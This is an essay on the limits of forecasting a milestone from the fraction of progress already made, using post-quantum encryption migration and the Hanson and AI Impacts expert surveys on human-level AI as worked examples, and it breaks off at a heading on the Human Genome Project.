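# How to judge whether a technological milestone is "on schedule": the limits of progress-fraction arguments

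## What a progress-fraction argument claims and what it assumes

A progress-fraction argument is an estimate of when work will be finished, based on the share already done and the time that share took. People use these estimates to judge whether technologies that are years or decades from completion, such as fusion power or AI with human-level abilities, are early, late or on schedule. A computer copying files can calculate the time remaining in the same way. If it has copied 2 of 10 gigabytes in three minutes, it has done a fifth of the job, so the whole job should take fifteen minutes, of which twelve remain.

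These messages are often badly wrong, even though the software has an exact count of the bytes still to copy. Microsoft's *Why does the copy dialog give such horrible estimates?*, a post on the company's developer blog, explains that the disk or network may slow down or speed up at any moment, and that there is very little history to go by at the start of a copy. The post compares the software to a listener who must keep predicting when someone counting aloud will reach 100. At one number per second, the listener predicts 100 seconds. Although the listener does the arithmetic correctly every time, the prediction rises to 200 seconds when the counter slows down over four and five, then falls to 50 when the counter speeds through the next few numbers.

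### The general form

A milestone is a state of a technology that a planner or forecaster expects by some date, and its end point is the exact condition that counts as having reached it. If the milestone is working fusion power, the end point could be that a plant has sold electricity to the grid for a full year. The progress fraction, f, is the share of the distance from a starting point to the end point covered so far.

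A survey question in AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (the abbreviation means human-level AI) shows what goes into that fraction. The question asked machine-learning researchers to think of three levels of progress in their own area: A, where it stood when they began working in it; B, where it stands now; and C, where it would need to be for software to have roughly human abilities at the area's tasks. The progress fraction is the distance from A to B as a share of the distance from A to C:

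f = (B − A) / (C − A)

If the work covered f in t years, its average rate was f/t per year. A share of 1 − f remains, and at the same rate it will take

time left = (1 − f) ÷ (f/t) = t(1 − f)/f

AI Impacts gets the same number. It divides the years spent so far by the fraction of progress made to get the total, then subtracts the years already spent. A project that covered a quarter of the distance in ten years has thirty years to go.

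Forecasters often cannot measure the distance to the end point directly, so they use an indicator, a measured quantity that stands for progress, such as a test score for an AI system or the temperature of a fusion plasma. The arithmetic is the same as with gigabytes, whether or not the indicator is a good one.

### Three meanings of "on schedule"

The formula gives a finishing date. We can call that date early or late only by comparing it with another date, and people who say "on schedule" may have any of three such dates in mind.

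A milestone can be early or late against three kinds of date. The first is the date in a plan. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes, and its *Ten Best Practices* describes a baseline schedule as the basis for managing a programme's scope, resources and time. Managers report performance against that schedule and watch for expected completion dates that differ from it. The second is the date in a forecast, which can also be called a baseline. A forecast is not a promise, so lateness against it may mean only that the forecaster was wrong. The third is the date by which someone needs the result. Planners do not choose that date and may not know it, and it can move while the work goes on as before.

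The US government's change of encryption methods shows how far a plan and a forecast can diverge. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break some widely used encryption, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published resistant replacements in August 2024. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), the government plans to move all federal systems to them by 2035, with deadlines at the end of 2030 and 2031 for the most sensitive systems. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports NIST's finding that past transitions took 10 to 20 years from standardisation to full integration. Counting from 2024, this gives a rough forecast of completion between 2034 and 2044. If the agencies finish in 2035, they will be on schedule against the plan and near the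 early end of the forecast.

The date of need depends on when a code-breaking quantum computer appears and how long the data must stay secret. Estimates of the first vary widely. ExecutiveGov's *GAO: Federal Agencies Not Ready for Quantum Threat* reports that most industry experts expect such a computer, possibly as soon as the 2030s, while some put it 10 to 20 years away. The second matters because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once the computer exists. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) therefore argued that systems meant to keep long-term secrets should migrate earlier than the rest. Suppose medical records must stay private for twenty years and the computer arrives in 2040. Any record sent under the old encryption after 2020 would then be open to exposure before its twenty years are up. The date of need for those records would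 have been 2020, four years before the replacement standards existed, and a migration that ends exactly on plan in 2035 would be fifteen years late.

Plans can also change. On December 3, 2026, NIST announced that it would publish a more aggressive timeline for retiring the old methods, citing rapid advances in AI and quantum computing. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* notes that it gave no revised dates. When the new dates appear, an agency that was on plan in November could be behind plan even if the number of systems it has converted is the same.

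### The five premises

Whichever date serves for the comparison, the estimate of the time left depends on five premises.

1. The end point stays fixed. C in the survey question has to be the same condition throughout, and the same for everyone who gives an estimate. The encryption change could end when the priority systems have switched or when the last system has, and the same work to date is a larger fraction of the first distance than of the second.

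2. Distances along the way can be compared on a meaningful scale. "A tenth of the way" makes sense in bytes or kilometres, because the first tenth and the last are the same size. There is no agreed unit for skill at reasoning or translation, and the choice of scale can change the fraction a great deal, as when someone replaces an ordinary scale with a logarithmic one, on which each equal step is a multiplication.

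3. The record of past progress is correct. Work that counts as done must really be done. GAO advises programmes to update their schedules with actual progress, and to train the people who do the updating.

4. The rate on that scale stays steady or changes in a known way. File copying meets the other four premises and fails on this one. A known change is harmless, because the forecaster can put it into the calculation, but it can matter enormously. Suppose a field covered 10% of the distance in its first twenty years. At a steady rate it has 180 years to go. If its speed instead doubles with each new twenty-year period, it covers a further 20% in the next period and 40% in the one after, and it finishes about 48 years from now.

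5. The measure covers everything the milestone needs. A part that the measure leaves out can hold up the whole, however well the measured parts are going.

AI Impacts states two such assumptions in its own extrapolation. It assumes that AI progresses at the average rate people have observed so far (premise 4) and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level (a version of premise 5). The group itself points out a weakness in the second assumption: some subfields that matter for human-level AI may not exist yet, in which case no survey of present researchers could include them.

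Encryption provides a numerical example of the gap. The internet company Cloudflare reported that 73% of the human traffic through its network now has post-quantum protection (Fakti.bg, *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*). If that figure is used as the progress fraction for the whole change, counting from the standards of August 2024, the formula gives about ten months to go, with completion in the autumn of 2027. No one involved expects the change to be complete by then. Traffic through one network is an indicator, and it leaves out most of what an organisation must replace, including digital signatures, security hardware and devices that are hard to update.

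A steady migration of federal systems from August 2024 to the end of 2035 should be about a fifth complete by December 2026. To check this, an agency needs a full list of the systems it has to convert. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* describes a GAO audit, covering February 2024 to September 2025, which found that most agencies' inventories did not identify all of their high-impact systems or high-value assets. Without a complete inventory, an agency can count the systems it has converted but can't reliably calculate what fraction of the total they make up.

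### How errors in the fraction grow

Even if all five premises hold, someone has to estimate f, and the formula is very sensitive to f when f is small. For a technology with t = 20 years of work behind it, the time left is 380 years if the progress fraction is 5%, 180 years if it is 10%, and 80 years if it is 20%. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that the fraction for AI was between 5% and 10%, and the two ends of that range give estimates 200 years apart.

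The slope of the formula gives the size of the effect. Write the time left as t/f − t. Its derivative with respect to f is

−t/f²

The minus sign means that a larger fraction leaves less time. Because the denominator is squared, the estimate of remaining time is much more sensitive to f when f is small. With t = 20 and f = 0.05, the slope is −20/0.0025, or −8,000 years per unit of f, which is 80 years per percentage point. At f = 0.5, it is less than ten months per percentage point.

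| Progress fraction after 20 years | Years left | Change in years left per percentage point | Years left if the true fraction is one point lower, or one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | −80 | 480, or 313 |
| 10% | 180 | −20 | 202, or 162 |
| 20% | 80 | −5 | 85, or 75 |
| 50% | 20 | −0.8 | 20.8, or 19.2 |
| 80% | 5 | −0.3 | 5.3, or 4.7 |

Underestimating f also shifts the date more than overestimating it by the same amount. If the true value is 5%, a guess of 4% adds 100 years, while a guess of 6% removes only 67. So even if several people's errors in guessing f cancel out, the resulting dates will still be too late on average. In this example, the two guesses give 480 and 313 years, which average 397 instead of the correct 380.

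The table compares five projects, each after twenty years of work. Within a single project, t grows along with f, so the estimate improves more slowly than it does across the table. If the project runs at a steady rate and takes T years in total, then t = fT and the slope becomes −T/f. For a 400-year project, an error of one percentage point in f shifts the estimate by about 80 years when the work is 5% complete and by about 8 years when it is half complete.

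The estimated total is t/f, so halving the fraction f doubles the estimate. In a young field, a careful observer could easily mistake 10% for 5%, but hardly anyone would mistake 80% for 40%. A young field also has a short history from which to judge its rate of progress, a problem Microsoft's post describes at the start of a file copy. This uncertainty adds to the error in f.

Late in a project, the error is small in years but can still be large relative to the time remaining. If a project is 95% complete after twenty years, about thirteen months are left. An error of one percentage point changes that estimate to ten or fifteen months, which matters to someone who has to book a launch date.

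### When the argument is sound

Suppose a road crew has surfaced 40 of 100 kilometres over even ground in eight months. The crew has good reason to expect twelve more months of work, because surveyors have measured the road, each kilometre takes about the same labour, an inspector can check the finished stretch, and only surfacing remains. A factory partway through an order for a thousand identical parts is in the same position if its machines keep running at the same speed.

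Large engineering programmes are rarely like this, because their parts differ in size and depend on one another. GAO tells auditors to look for the critical path, the longest chain of activities that must happen in sequence, which determines the earliest date the programme can finish. A programme may have completed 95 of its 100 activities and still be years from the end if the other five are long and must happen one after another.

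In *When Can We Trust Progress Estimators for SQL Queries?*, a 2005 conference paper, Chaudhuri, Kaushik and Ramamurthy worked out exactly when a progress estimate can be trusted for one kind of job, a database search. In a small version of their example, the search reads a table of 1,000 rows and looks up matches for certain rows in a second, larger table. Nearly every row takes one step, but one row somewhere after the 900th may match either about 9,000 rows in the second table or none. The whole search takes about 10,000 steps in the first case and about 1,000 in the second. After 900 rows, the search is therefore either about 9% or about 90% complete, and the data it has read so far is the same in both cases.

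From this the researchers proved that any estimator with only the data read so far and summary statistics about each table can, in the worst case, guarantee essentially nothing better than "between 0% and 100%". The simplest estimator, the share of input rows already read, works well when every row takes roughly the same amount of work, or when the rows that take more work are spread evenly through the table. Their experiments suggested that such favourable cases are common in practice. But Chaudhuri and colleagues also showed that an estimator cannot detect, while the search is running, whether the case is favourable. The road crew avoids this problem only because surveyors have already covered the remaining 60 kilometres.

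## Expert estimates of the fraction of the way to human-level AI

Nobody can directly measure the distance to human-level AI, so Robin Hanson asked researchers to estimate it. Between 2012 and 2017, he collected answers from about 15 experts, most of whom estimated progress in one field of AI over the previous twenty years. In 2016, AI Impacts got answers to a similar question from 111 machine-learning researchers. In both surveys, a field reaches human level when software can do its tasks about as well as people can.

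### Hanson's survey

Hanson worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then NASA. In 2012 he presented a paper at UAI, a conference on probability methods in AI, and compared the field with the one he had known two decades earlier. He guessed that the areas he knew best, those related to probability, had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level AI in those twenty years, and he had noticed no acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He wrote that if other areas were similar, AI probably had at least a century to go at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries.

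He then put the question to experts he met at talks and workshops, and added their answers to his post one by one. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects them. The last column of the table gives t(1 − f)/f for each answer, with t = 20.

| Year | Expert | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left, from the year of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Several UAI attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
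| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | None |
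| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
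| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already at human level | Not given | None |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet many conditions at once, as in making a timetable without clashes. Software had reached human level in this field before the twenty-year period began, so no distance remained to estimate. Peter Norvig of Google agreed with Faltings about that field and with Cardie about language. His fuller answer to Hanson, which does not fit the table, was that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while deeper question answering still had far to go.

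In April 2020, AI Impacts extrapolated from these answers and got a median of 372 more years, which puts human-level AI in 2392. The formula gives the same result for a single answer of 5% in 2012. If 20 years of work covered 5% of the distance, the whole distance would take 400 years at the same rate, and 28 of those years had passed by 2020.

The sample is a weak basis for such a precise number. Hanson asked people he happened to meet, and their estimates differ by a factor of forty or more. Asking a few more language researchers would have shortened the median considerably. The respondents may also have been estimating different kinds of progress. Meese studies early vision in humans, so his 5% may describe how well scientists understand human vision rather than how well software sees.

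To make the answers more comparable, Hanson added a rule that experts should judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define an area in which there has been great progress. For example, few people in 1992 would have named web search as a field of AI, and it became a recognised area largely because it worked. A list of fields drawn up in 1992 avoids this hindsight and includes the fields that later stalled.

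A drawback of the rule is that it excludes progress on problems that nobody had yet named. A new technique such as deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data, counts only through its effects on older fields such as vision or translation.

### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used Hanson's method on a larger and less haphazard sample. Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran it with three collaborators. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they contacted 1,634 researchers and 352 (21%) responded. Each participant received a random selection of the questions, so only 111 answered the one about fractions.

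Those researchers first said which area they had worked in longest, and for how many years. They then estimated the area's progress fraction, counting from its state when they started. Finally, they said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

The question differs from Hanson's in two ways. It covers each person's own career instead of a fixed twenty years, so t varies between answers. It also leaves out his rule about judging a field as people conceived it at the start, so a researcher could name "deep learning" and measure its progress against whatever deep learning had come to mean by 2016.

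AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers. It excluded the four that put progress at 100% or more because it wanted to know how far the unfinished fields had to go. This pushes the result later, but the effect is small, since including the four answers would move the median only two places along the ranked list.

| Group | Answers | Median years left, from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
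| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 20 or more years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 10 or more years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| Broad fields, such as machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| Narrow fields, such as robotics | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

The difference between the estimates for broad and narrow fields is odd. If machine learning as a whole reaches human level in 32 years, its parts should reach it by then too, yet researchers who answered for a single part implied a date 12 years later. The published counts for the two groups are also unreliable, since 69 and 70 add up to 139, far more than the total of 107.

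### Why veterans gave longer estimates

The 2016 survey gave a median about a tenth as long as Hanson's. Part of the difference is due to experience, because Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. In the 2016 sample, answers from people with that much experience implied 142 years, while answers from people with under ten years implied 24. The 142-year figure is a median of eight people's answers, so it depends on the middle two.

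One explanation is that progress had sped up. Suppose a field covered 4 units of distance in the twenty years before 2011 and 6 units in the five years after, and has 54 units left. A researcher who joined in 2011 has seen 6 of 60 units, or 10%, and the formula gives 45 more years. A researcher who joined in 1991 has seen 10 of 64 units, or about 16%, and the formula gives 135 more years. Both report the fraction correctly, but their dates differ because the second researcher's average includes the slower twenty years before 2011.

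There is some evidence that progress has accelerated. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their area was accelerating. All three of Hanson's experts who answered in 2012 reported no acceleration, while all four who reported acceleration answered in 2014 or later. Kelley, Kautz and Legault placed the change within the previous two to five years, when deep learning was spreading through the field.

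But only a very large speed-up could explain the whole gap. Counted from 2016, the veterans' median was 146 years and the newcomers' was 28. If both groups described the field correctly, its average speed since the newcomers arrived must have been about five times its average speed over the veterans' careers.

The same gap could also appear if researchers gave similar percentages however long they had worked. If three researchers with 5, 16 and 25 years in the field all said 15%, the formula would give 24, 87 and 138 years from 2020, very close to the actual medians of 24, 86 and 142. The real answers varied widely, so this doesn't prove that people picked a number that felt like "a little way" and ignored their starting point. But starting points should have affected the answers. If the field had moved at a steady pace and the newcomer's 15% was right, the researcher with 25 years in the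 field should have said 47%.

Selection may also have widened the gap. Newcomers tend to join fast-moving areas, while people who have spent twenty years on one problem are, almost by definition, working on one that remains unsolved. AI Impacts adds that less experienced researchers may overrate the progress they have seen.

It is unclear how much each of these contributed, but they have different implications for a forecast. If the acceleration was real and lasting, the newcomers' rate was the better guide, and even their dates were probably too late. If it was a temporary burst, the veterans' long average was safer. Hanson's own field shows how a burst can distort an estimated trend. He wrote that progress in probability methods had arguably slowed when measured over thirty years, because the longer period included Judea Pearl's 1988 book, a major advance.

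### Whether the matching forecast is independent support

The 2016 survey also asked researchers directly how many years it would take to have an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 40 years, or 36 counted from 2020, the same figure AI Impacts got from the fractions.

The two methods were not independent, so their agreement to the year is weaker support than it seems. Both sets of answers came from the same pool of researchers in the same sitting. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows the forecasting questions in part one of seven and the fraction question in part four. Respondents had therefore already given dates or probabilities for machines overtaking human workers when they estimated the fraction, and may have chosen a percentage to match.

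The direct forecast also depended heavily on the wording. When the survey asked for the probability within 40 years, instead of the number of years to an even chance, the median fell from 50% to 30%. When it asked about the automation of all occupations, the median time to an even chance rose to 90 years. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2017) points out that the questions about tasks and occupations are basically the same, yet their reported averages were 2062 and 2139. It says this evidence makes it hard to argue that AI experts had a strong opinion at all.

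With so many figures to choose from, it is easy to find two that match. For example, ninety years from 2016 is 2106, the date implied by the fractions from researchers with ten or more years in their field. Anyone who preferred the later date could have cited that agreement instead.

The two 36-year figures also should have differed, because AI Impacts' extrapolation stops when the median field reaches human level, while half the fields still fall short of it. Machines that beat human workers at every task should arrive later, perhaps much later.

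### Hanson's case for asking veterans

Hanson defended his method by pointing out that researchers give inconsistent forecasts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he accepted that researchers usually say 40 or 50 years when asked about human-level AI in general. He doubted that anyone should believe them, because the same people give much longer times when the question is how soon most workers will lose their jobs.

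Hanson's explanation came from construal-level theory in psychology, which holds that people rely on simple theories and neglect messy details when they think about something broad and far away. A researcher who has worked on one hard problem for twenty years knows the obstacles that remain. Hanson therefore trusted that researcher's account of progress on the problem more than the same person's forecast for AI as a whole.

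The survey answers fit this account fairly well. Researchers who answered for narrow fields implied later dates than those who answered for machine learning as a whole. Slate Star Codex described a similar pattern in the forecasts for particular tasks. Respondents expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller in 26 years but to take over AI research only after about 80, possibly because they knew in detail how hard their own work was.

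But a researcher can know the obstacles without knowing how many of them will need a separate solution. Hanson argued in the same interview that intelligence consists of many tools, few of them very general, and that most innovation comes in small steps. On that view, a long list of unsolved problems means a long wait. But if one general method can remove many obstacles at once, the veteran's list is a poor guide to the time left, even if every item on it is correct.

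Hanson also said that past experience is relevant only while the field remains in a similar regime, with similar kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives. He did not think the regime had changed. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he answered people who pointed to cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data by noting that most earlier AI booms had those too, yet machines kept replacing workers at a slow and steady rate.

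### The old answers against AI in 2025 and 2026

Hanson's experts gave rates as well as fractions, and the rates imply where each field should be by now.

Language is the clearest case. At Cardie's rate of 20% in twenty years, the field would have come 33% of the way to human-level ability by 2026. Kautz's estimate of 10% implies 15%. By 2025, according to Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, AI systems could hold an "erudite conversation on literally any subject". They also translate and answer questions about long documents, including the deeper questions that Norvig thought were far off in 2014. Hanson's rule does not make the estimates more plausible, because translation and question answering were already central to the field in 1993. It would be hard to argue that two-thirds of the distance from the field's 1993 state to human ability still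 remains.

Video description has changed about as much. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the 2012 conference was a system that wrote sentences about short videos. *Video In Sentences Out* (2012) reports a test on 749 videos. The system compared each video with 48 classes of action and wrote a sentence for each of the three most likely. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences true, and only 7.9% described a salient event in the video. For about half the videos, at least one of the three sentences was true. General-purpose models now accept ordinary video and describe it in free text, without a fixed list of actions.

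The 26.7% is not a progress fraction, because the judges did not rate sentences written by people and the test therefore has no human level to measure against. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggested at the time that judges should rate a blind mix of human and machine sentences, which would have supplied a human score for comparison.

Mitchell's 5% for analogical reasoning would have become 8.5% by 2026. Her early research used letter-string puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" By the early 2020s, general-purpose language models could solve most such puzzles, although nobody had built them to do so. Success on these puzzles does not settle how well a model draws comparisons between whole situations. But the puzzles were a large part of the field as Mitchell would have conceived it in 1992, and Hanson's rule applies to that conception of the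 field.

The pessimism has held up best for grasping. Dollar's answer of under 1% implies that robots needed about two thousand more years to handle objects as well as people do. Even in 2014 he saw noticeable acceleration, and one of Hanson's readers thought the estimate implausibly low. But progress on physical work still lags behind progress on computer work. The Anthropic researcher Tao Lin, for example, personally forecasts "broadly superhuman" AI by roughly the end of 2027, but the Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports his caution that replacing physical labour at scale would require companies to design better robots first and then build billions of them.

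Some of the other answers are hard to check. Knowledge representation is the study of how to store knowledge in a form that software can reason with. Shanahan's 10% for this field has no obvious test, because language models store knowledge in a form that few people in 1992 had in mind. A system can reach human level at the tasks researchers wanted a representation for, even if they have made little progress on the representation itself.

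Where these extrapolations can be checked, their main fault is that they assume a steady rate of progress. Cardie may have been right in 2013 that language processing had come 20% of the way, but the next thirteen years were very different from the previous twenty. The field's methods changed, and Hanson had said that this kind of regime change would make past experience irrelevant. Critics of his method have also objected that progress may follow computing power, which had been growing exponentially all along.

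The implied dates for human-level AI as a whole, 2056 and 2392, are still in the future, so nobody can check them yet. Current forecasts give much earlier dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of forecasts from November 2026, sees a substantial chance, though under 50%, that in 2027 developers will build an AI that can fully automate AI research. The median respondent in 2016 thought it would take 50 years to reach an even chance of automating the job of AI researcher.

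### Hanson's later views

Hanson still expects human-level AI to take a long time, but he no longer relies mainly on the survey. In the early 2020s, when GPT-3 and DALL-E were making news, he gave a median date of roughly 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*. He was "pretty sure" human-level AI would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. His median is earlier than the 2192 to 2392 implied by his original 5 to 10%. His stated reasons were that impressive demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and that AI still earned a very small and slowly rising share of what the world economy pays for work.

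Robin Hanson's most recent statement dates from about 2026, in Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*. He says that over the last few years he has come to fear and maybe even expect a longer wait than he had hoped for the future in his book *The Age of Em*. That future is a world run by computer emulations of human brains, so the remark concerns one route to human-level AI and leaves open how soon another might succeed. In Nothing Human's *robin hanson on cultural evolution*, he gives a more general reason to expect delay: standard models of economic growth imply that innovation slows to a stop when population declines.

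## Why the fraction depends on the scale chosen

The experts Hanson and AI Impacts surveyed estimated progress in percentages, but neither survey defined a unit of progress. When one researcher says that analogical reasoning has come 5% of the way, a colleague could agree about every advance and still put the figure at 1% or 30%.

### Ranks, intervals and ratios

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens responded to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure a sensation, such as the loudness of a tone. He argued that there are several kinds of measurement, each permitting different arithmetic.

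An ordinal scale only puts things in order. An interval scale also has equal steps, and a ratio scale adds a true zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives examples. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the gap between 3 and 4 need not equal the gap between 9 and 10. Celsius has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C. Kelvin, length and mass have a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful for them.

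A progress fraction is one difference divided by another. It needs equal steps but can do without a true zero. Water on its way from 20°C to 100°C is halfway at 60°C. It is also halfway on a Fahrenheit thermometer, where it started at 68, has reached 140 and will boil at 212. Converting from one interval scale to another multiplies every value by some number *a* and adds some number *b*, and both cancel out of the fraction:

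[(aB + b) − (aA + b)] / [(aC + b) − (aA + b)] = (B − A) / (C − A)

On an ordinal scale, the progress fraction depends on how the ranks are numbered. Suppose a laboratory has spent three years developing hard coatings. Its first coating matched the mineral at 1 on the Mohs scale, its best now matches the mineral at 9, and the laboratory wants to reach 10. The formula gives a progress fraction of 8/9, or 89%, with four and a half months to go. But Mohs numbers show only which mineral scratches which. The laboratory could relabel the ten minerals 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, and the labels would still match every scratch test. The best coating would then be at 512, almost exactly halfway, with three more years to go.

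"Halfway" has no meaning on a scale that only ranks states, because relabeling the states can produce any fraction between 0 and 1. If the starting point is 0 and the end point is 1, the present state could be labeled 0.01 or 0.99 without changing the order.

Stevens did not want to forbid such arithmetic altogether, noting that psychologists often average ordinal scores and get useful results, though the practice is strictly improper. The size of the error depends on how unequal the steps are. Hanson's experts may have had roughly equal steps in mind when they gave their percentages, but nobody can check that without a unit of measurement.

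### Counting dollars or counting powers of ten

Money has equal steps and a true zero, but it still allows more than one progress fraction. The AI researcher Mark Xu gives the example of $1 that grows by 10% a year until it becomes $10 billion, which takes about 241 years. Measured in dollars, the balance is a tenth of the way there at $1 billion. It takes about 217 years to reach that point and another 24 to reach $10 billion. Someone who multiplied 217 by ten would predict a total of about 2,170 years, nine times the actual figure.

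The owner could count powers of ten instead. The balance has to grow tenfold ten times, so at $10 it is a tenth of the way there. It reaches $10 after about 24 years, and multiplying that by ten gives the correct total time.

| Balance | Years so far | Fraction, counting dollars | Years left on that fraction | Fraction, counting powers of ten | Years left on that fraction, and in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
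| $10 | 24 | 0.00000009% | 27 billion | 10% | 217 |
| $100,000 | 121 | 0.001% | 12 million | 50% | 121 |
| $1 billion | 217 | 10% | 1,957 | 90% | 24 |
| $5 billion | 234 | 50% | 234 | 97% | 7 |

The logarithmic scale works here because the account pays interest on its whole balance. It fails when the balance grows by a fixed amount each year. Suppose someone starts with $1 and puts $1,000 in a drawer every year, aiming for $10,000. After one year the saver has $1,001. In dollars, that is 10% of the way to the goal, which correctly implies nine more years of saving. On a logarithmic scale it is 75% of the way, which implies only four more months.

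A logarithmic fraction also needs a true zero, because adding a constant to every value changes the ratios between them. The water at 60°C is 68% of the way to boiling using logarithms of the Celsius readings, 64% using Fahrenheit and 53% using Kelvin. Only the Kelvin figure is physically meaningful, because the zeros of the other two scales are arbitrary. So Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales, which have a true zero.

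Premises 2 and 4 therefore need to be tested together. The savings grow steadily in powers of ten but ever faster in dollars, so a claim that progress is "steady" is incomplete unless it names the scale. It is also too easy to find a scale on which past progress was steady. For example, if an analyst numbers each past state of a technology by the year it occurred, progress will have run at exactly one unit per year. But placing the end point on that scale requires knowing its arrival date, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

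### The objection from computing power

Xu used the savings example to introduce an objection to Hanson's forecast. Xu developed this objection from interviews with Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI. It begins with what else happened while the experts' fields were advancing.

1. At about 5% progress every twenty years, Hanson's survey implies 372 more years.

2. Over twenty years of that kind, the computing available for AI research grew about 1,000-fold.

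3. To project the same rate of progress forward is to assume that the conditions behind it continue, including the growth in computing. There are 18.6 twenty-year periods in 372 years, and 18.6 successive thousandfold increases come to about 10⁵⁶.

4. Xu's more careful estimate separates money from prices. If the world economy grows by 3.5% a year for 372 years, and spending on the largest AI training run grows with it, that spending rises by a factor of about 10⁵. If the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar buys about 10⁴⁸ times more. Together these give 10⁵³.

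5. Training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. The largest training run at the end of the period would therefore use about 10⁷⁶.

That is vastly more computing than the evolution of all animal and human brains involved. It is also more than ordinary computers could have done with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth, given the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. Since evolution did produce human intelligence, Xu concludes that an extrapolation with this result must be wrong. He acknowledges that his figures exceed physical limits, but they would have been even larger if he had included the rising share of the economy that companies spend on AI.

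Hanson's forecast is linear in years but already logarithmic in computing, because each thousandfold increase adds the same 5%. Xu argues for a scale that puts still more weight on the end, so that the last few tenfold increases in resources cover most of the distance. He points out that a human brain has less than ten times as much tissue as a chimpanzee's, and that chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans. Yet observers would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as far less than 90% of the way to human level. The biological facts are solid, but the rating is a guess because nobody has built such a system.

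The objection is weaker against shorter forecasts. For the 142 years implied by the most experienced respondents in 2016, the same method gives about 10⁴³ operations, which Xu calls more arguable though still extremely high. But some of the respondents whose answers imply only a few decades had watched the computing used in the largest models grow tenfold a year, and no one could pay for that rate of growth for thirty years. If their fields' progress depended on that growth, a straight-line projection could predict human-level AI too early.

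### Whether Hanson has to accept the objection

One reply is that computing may not be what limits AI. If researchers do not know how to build a human-level system, unlimited computing won't help them, and the 372 years are the time they need to work out how. The 10⁵³ would then be a side effect of the long wait.

This reply is hard to reconcile with Hanson's own account of where ideas come from. His post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* tries to explain why algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow, have improved about as fast as the machines that run them. On one production-planning problem, solutions became 43 million times faster in fifteen years, about 1,000-fold from faster processors and 43,000-fold from better algorithms. One explanation he considers is that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas but cannot try most of them until hardware improves.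 He says this roughly fits what he has heard about how people design algorithms. If this explanation is right, a huge increase in computing would also bring a huge supply of tested ideas.

Hanson might instead accept the implication. In a passage Xu quotes, Hanson measures the distance in doublings of the world economy rather than in years. The economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries contain twenty doublings. If brain emulations arrived halfway through and made the economy double every month, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. On this reading, Hanson thinks human-level AI requires many more doublings of every research input, including computing. Hanson did not respond to a draft of Xu's argument, so this is an inference from his other writing.

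The position is consistent, but it requires Hanson to explain why human engineers, who can copy and test designs on purpose, would need so many times more computing than evolution did. It also means that the 372-year forecast is for a number of doublings, so the calendar date changes whenever growth speeds up or slows down.

### The Human Genome Project

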